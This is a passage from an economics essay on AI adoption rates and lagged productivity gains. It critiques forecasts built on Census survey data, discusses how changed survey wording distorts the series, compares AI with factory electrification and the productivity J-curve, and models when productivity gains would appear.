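That looks precise, but two survey points can't support a forecast. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the whole Census series, and the answer changes a lot with the surveys we choose:

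| Surveys used | Rise in use | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| December to August, rounded | 18% to 22% | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| The same surveys, unrounded | 17.8% to 22.4% | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| November 2025 to May 2026 | 17.3% to 19.5% | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| May to October 2026 | 19.5% to 24.6% | 1.6 | 3.5 |

Each row counts time from its last survey. Rounding alone changes the time to 50% by more than six months. Individual surveys are also noisy, and one in February showed use falling by 1.4 points in two weeks.

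Two points also aren't enough to determine where the curve levels off. The projection assumes every business will eventually use AI. If only 60% ever do, a logistic curve through the same two points reaches 50% after 4.8 years and never reaches 80%.

The curve may also overstate how quickly businesses would adopt AI if models stopped improving. Models improved throughout the period, and some businesses probably started using AI because of those improvements.

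The survey question has also changed twice. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, then broadened the question to cover any business function. About 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February. Combining the two series would show a jump that came largely from the change in wording.

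In October 2026, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its survey, following an executive order. Reported use fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among businesses that answered yes or no, the share saying yes rose from 27% to 28%, so the small fall is poor evidence that fewer were using AI. Reported use was 25.0% in the next survey.

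Businesses' own plans may be a better guide over a few months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20% to 23% of businesses surveyed between December and May expected to be using AI within six months. Actual use from June to November was about 21% to 25%. An earlier forecast was less accurate. According to TechInformed, a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that in late 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

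### Why benefits can take decades

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes the best-known case of a long delay in adopting a new technology. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew much faster over the next decade.

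A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft near the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine, so the machines had to stand within reach of the shaft. The first factories to adopt electricity often replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shaft and belts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually meant building a new factory, and owners had little reason to do that while the old one still made money. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is similar to a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts that drove its machines.

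Electrification is an imperfect guide to what would happen if AI progress stopped, though, because motors improved and power became cheaper during those forty years. Some owners were waiting for a better or cheaper product, whereas AI users would have no better model to wait for.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why measured productivity may fall at first. Suppose a company has 100 employees and sells $20 million of services a year, or $200,000 per employee. It moves ten of them from serving customers to redesigning the work around AI. Sales fall to $18 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten have produced a better way of working, which is valuable but doesn't appear in the accounts as output.

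Two years later all 100 are serving customers again, and the new process raises sales to $23 million. Measured productivity is now 15% above its starting level. This time the figure overstates the company's improvement, because it includes the return on the earlier investment but not what that investment cost. On a graph of measured productivity over time, the dip and the rise look like a J.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that by the end of 2017 US productivity was about 16% higher than official figures implied, once they included the unmeasured investment that accompanied computers and software. If companies are making similar investments in AI now, some of the benefits would arrive after AI progress stopped.

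But productivity would also stay flat if AI didn't help much, so a flat figure isn't evidence that a rise is coming. The theory is more convincing for a company that can show the investment, such as staff it has retrained or a process it has rebuilt. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI more broadly and invested more in it tended to perform better, but successful firms may just have more money to spend on AI.

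### Whether AI spreads faster than earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, because there is a limit to how fast people and institutions can adapt, and organisations will be especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They also think comparisons with earlier technologies overstate how fast AI is being adopted. Someone who asks a free chatbot one question a week counts as an adopter, as does someone who bought an expensive personal computer in the 1980s and probably used it for hours.

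The surveys support this view. Only 12% of US workers used generative AI daily in late 2025, less than a third of the share who used it at work at all. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

People who expect AI to spread faster can reply that it avoids much of what slowed electricity. Companies don't have to build new factories, since they can use AI through the computers and internet connections they already have. People can give it instructions in ordinary language. Agents can also do some of the work of adoption, such as writing the code that connects two databases, and they could still do this if progress stopped.

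Software development is a good test of these arguments because it is one of the easiest fields in which to adopt AI. The work is already digital, and automated tests catch many mistakes. If AI had spread slowly even there, the case for rapid diffusion would be weak.

Use of coding agents has spread quickly. By June 2026, about a year after the last of the mass-market agents arrived, the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The paper also reports that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. That average covers only people who chose the product, so it doesn't describe all programmers.

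The same research suggests that a lack of programming skill is a smaller obstacle than a lack of knowledge about the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time by Anthropic's strictest measure, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Across all sessions, novices at the task succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of it. Claude judged both success and expertise, and people who found the tool useless had probably stopped using it.

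The benefits have come more slowly. At the 718 companies that Chen and Stratton studied, finished work rose by at most 12% after firms adopted agents. The evidence from software therefore supports the optimists on how quickly people use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor on how slowly the benefits follow. Hospitals and insurers will probably take longer both to use AI and to benefit from it, because they have fewer automatic checks and their mistakes are more serious.

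### What the delay does to productivity figures

Because benefits lag, the economy could speed up after AI has stopped improving. Suppose all firms are the same size, and AI makes each one 10% more productive two years after it starts using it. If models stop improving when use is at 22%, and use then follows the 3.4-year projection, the result is:

| Years after models stop improving | Firms using AI | Gain in overall productivity |
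|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 37% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 56% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 85% | 7.3% |

AI adds about half a percentage point a year to productivity in the first two years and almost one point a year between the fourth and sixth years. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that models were improving faster than ever.

METR's estimates of time horizon rose about 90-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a period that covers most of the three years in which nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity. Flat economic figures are therefore weak evidence that AI has stopped improving.

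The productivity multipliers that labs report have the same problem on a smaller scale. If engineers report a 4x gain one year and 6x the next, the model may have improved, or the engineers may have learned to use the old one better. The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues suggests that better models matter more than practice, but it covers individual programmers and provides little evidence about companies that reorganise their work.

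A lab could distinguish gains due to better models from other gains by extending a staggered release so that a few randomly chosen teams stay on one model for a year. If those teams' output on comparable tasks kept rising, the increase would have to come from something else, such as practice or better tools.
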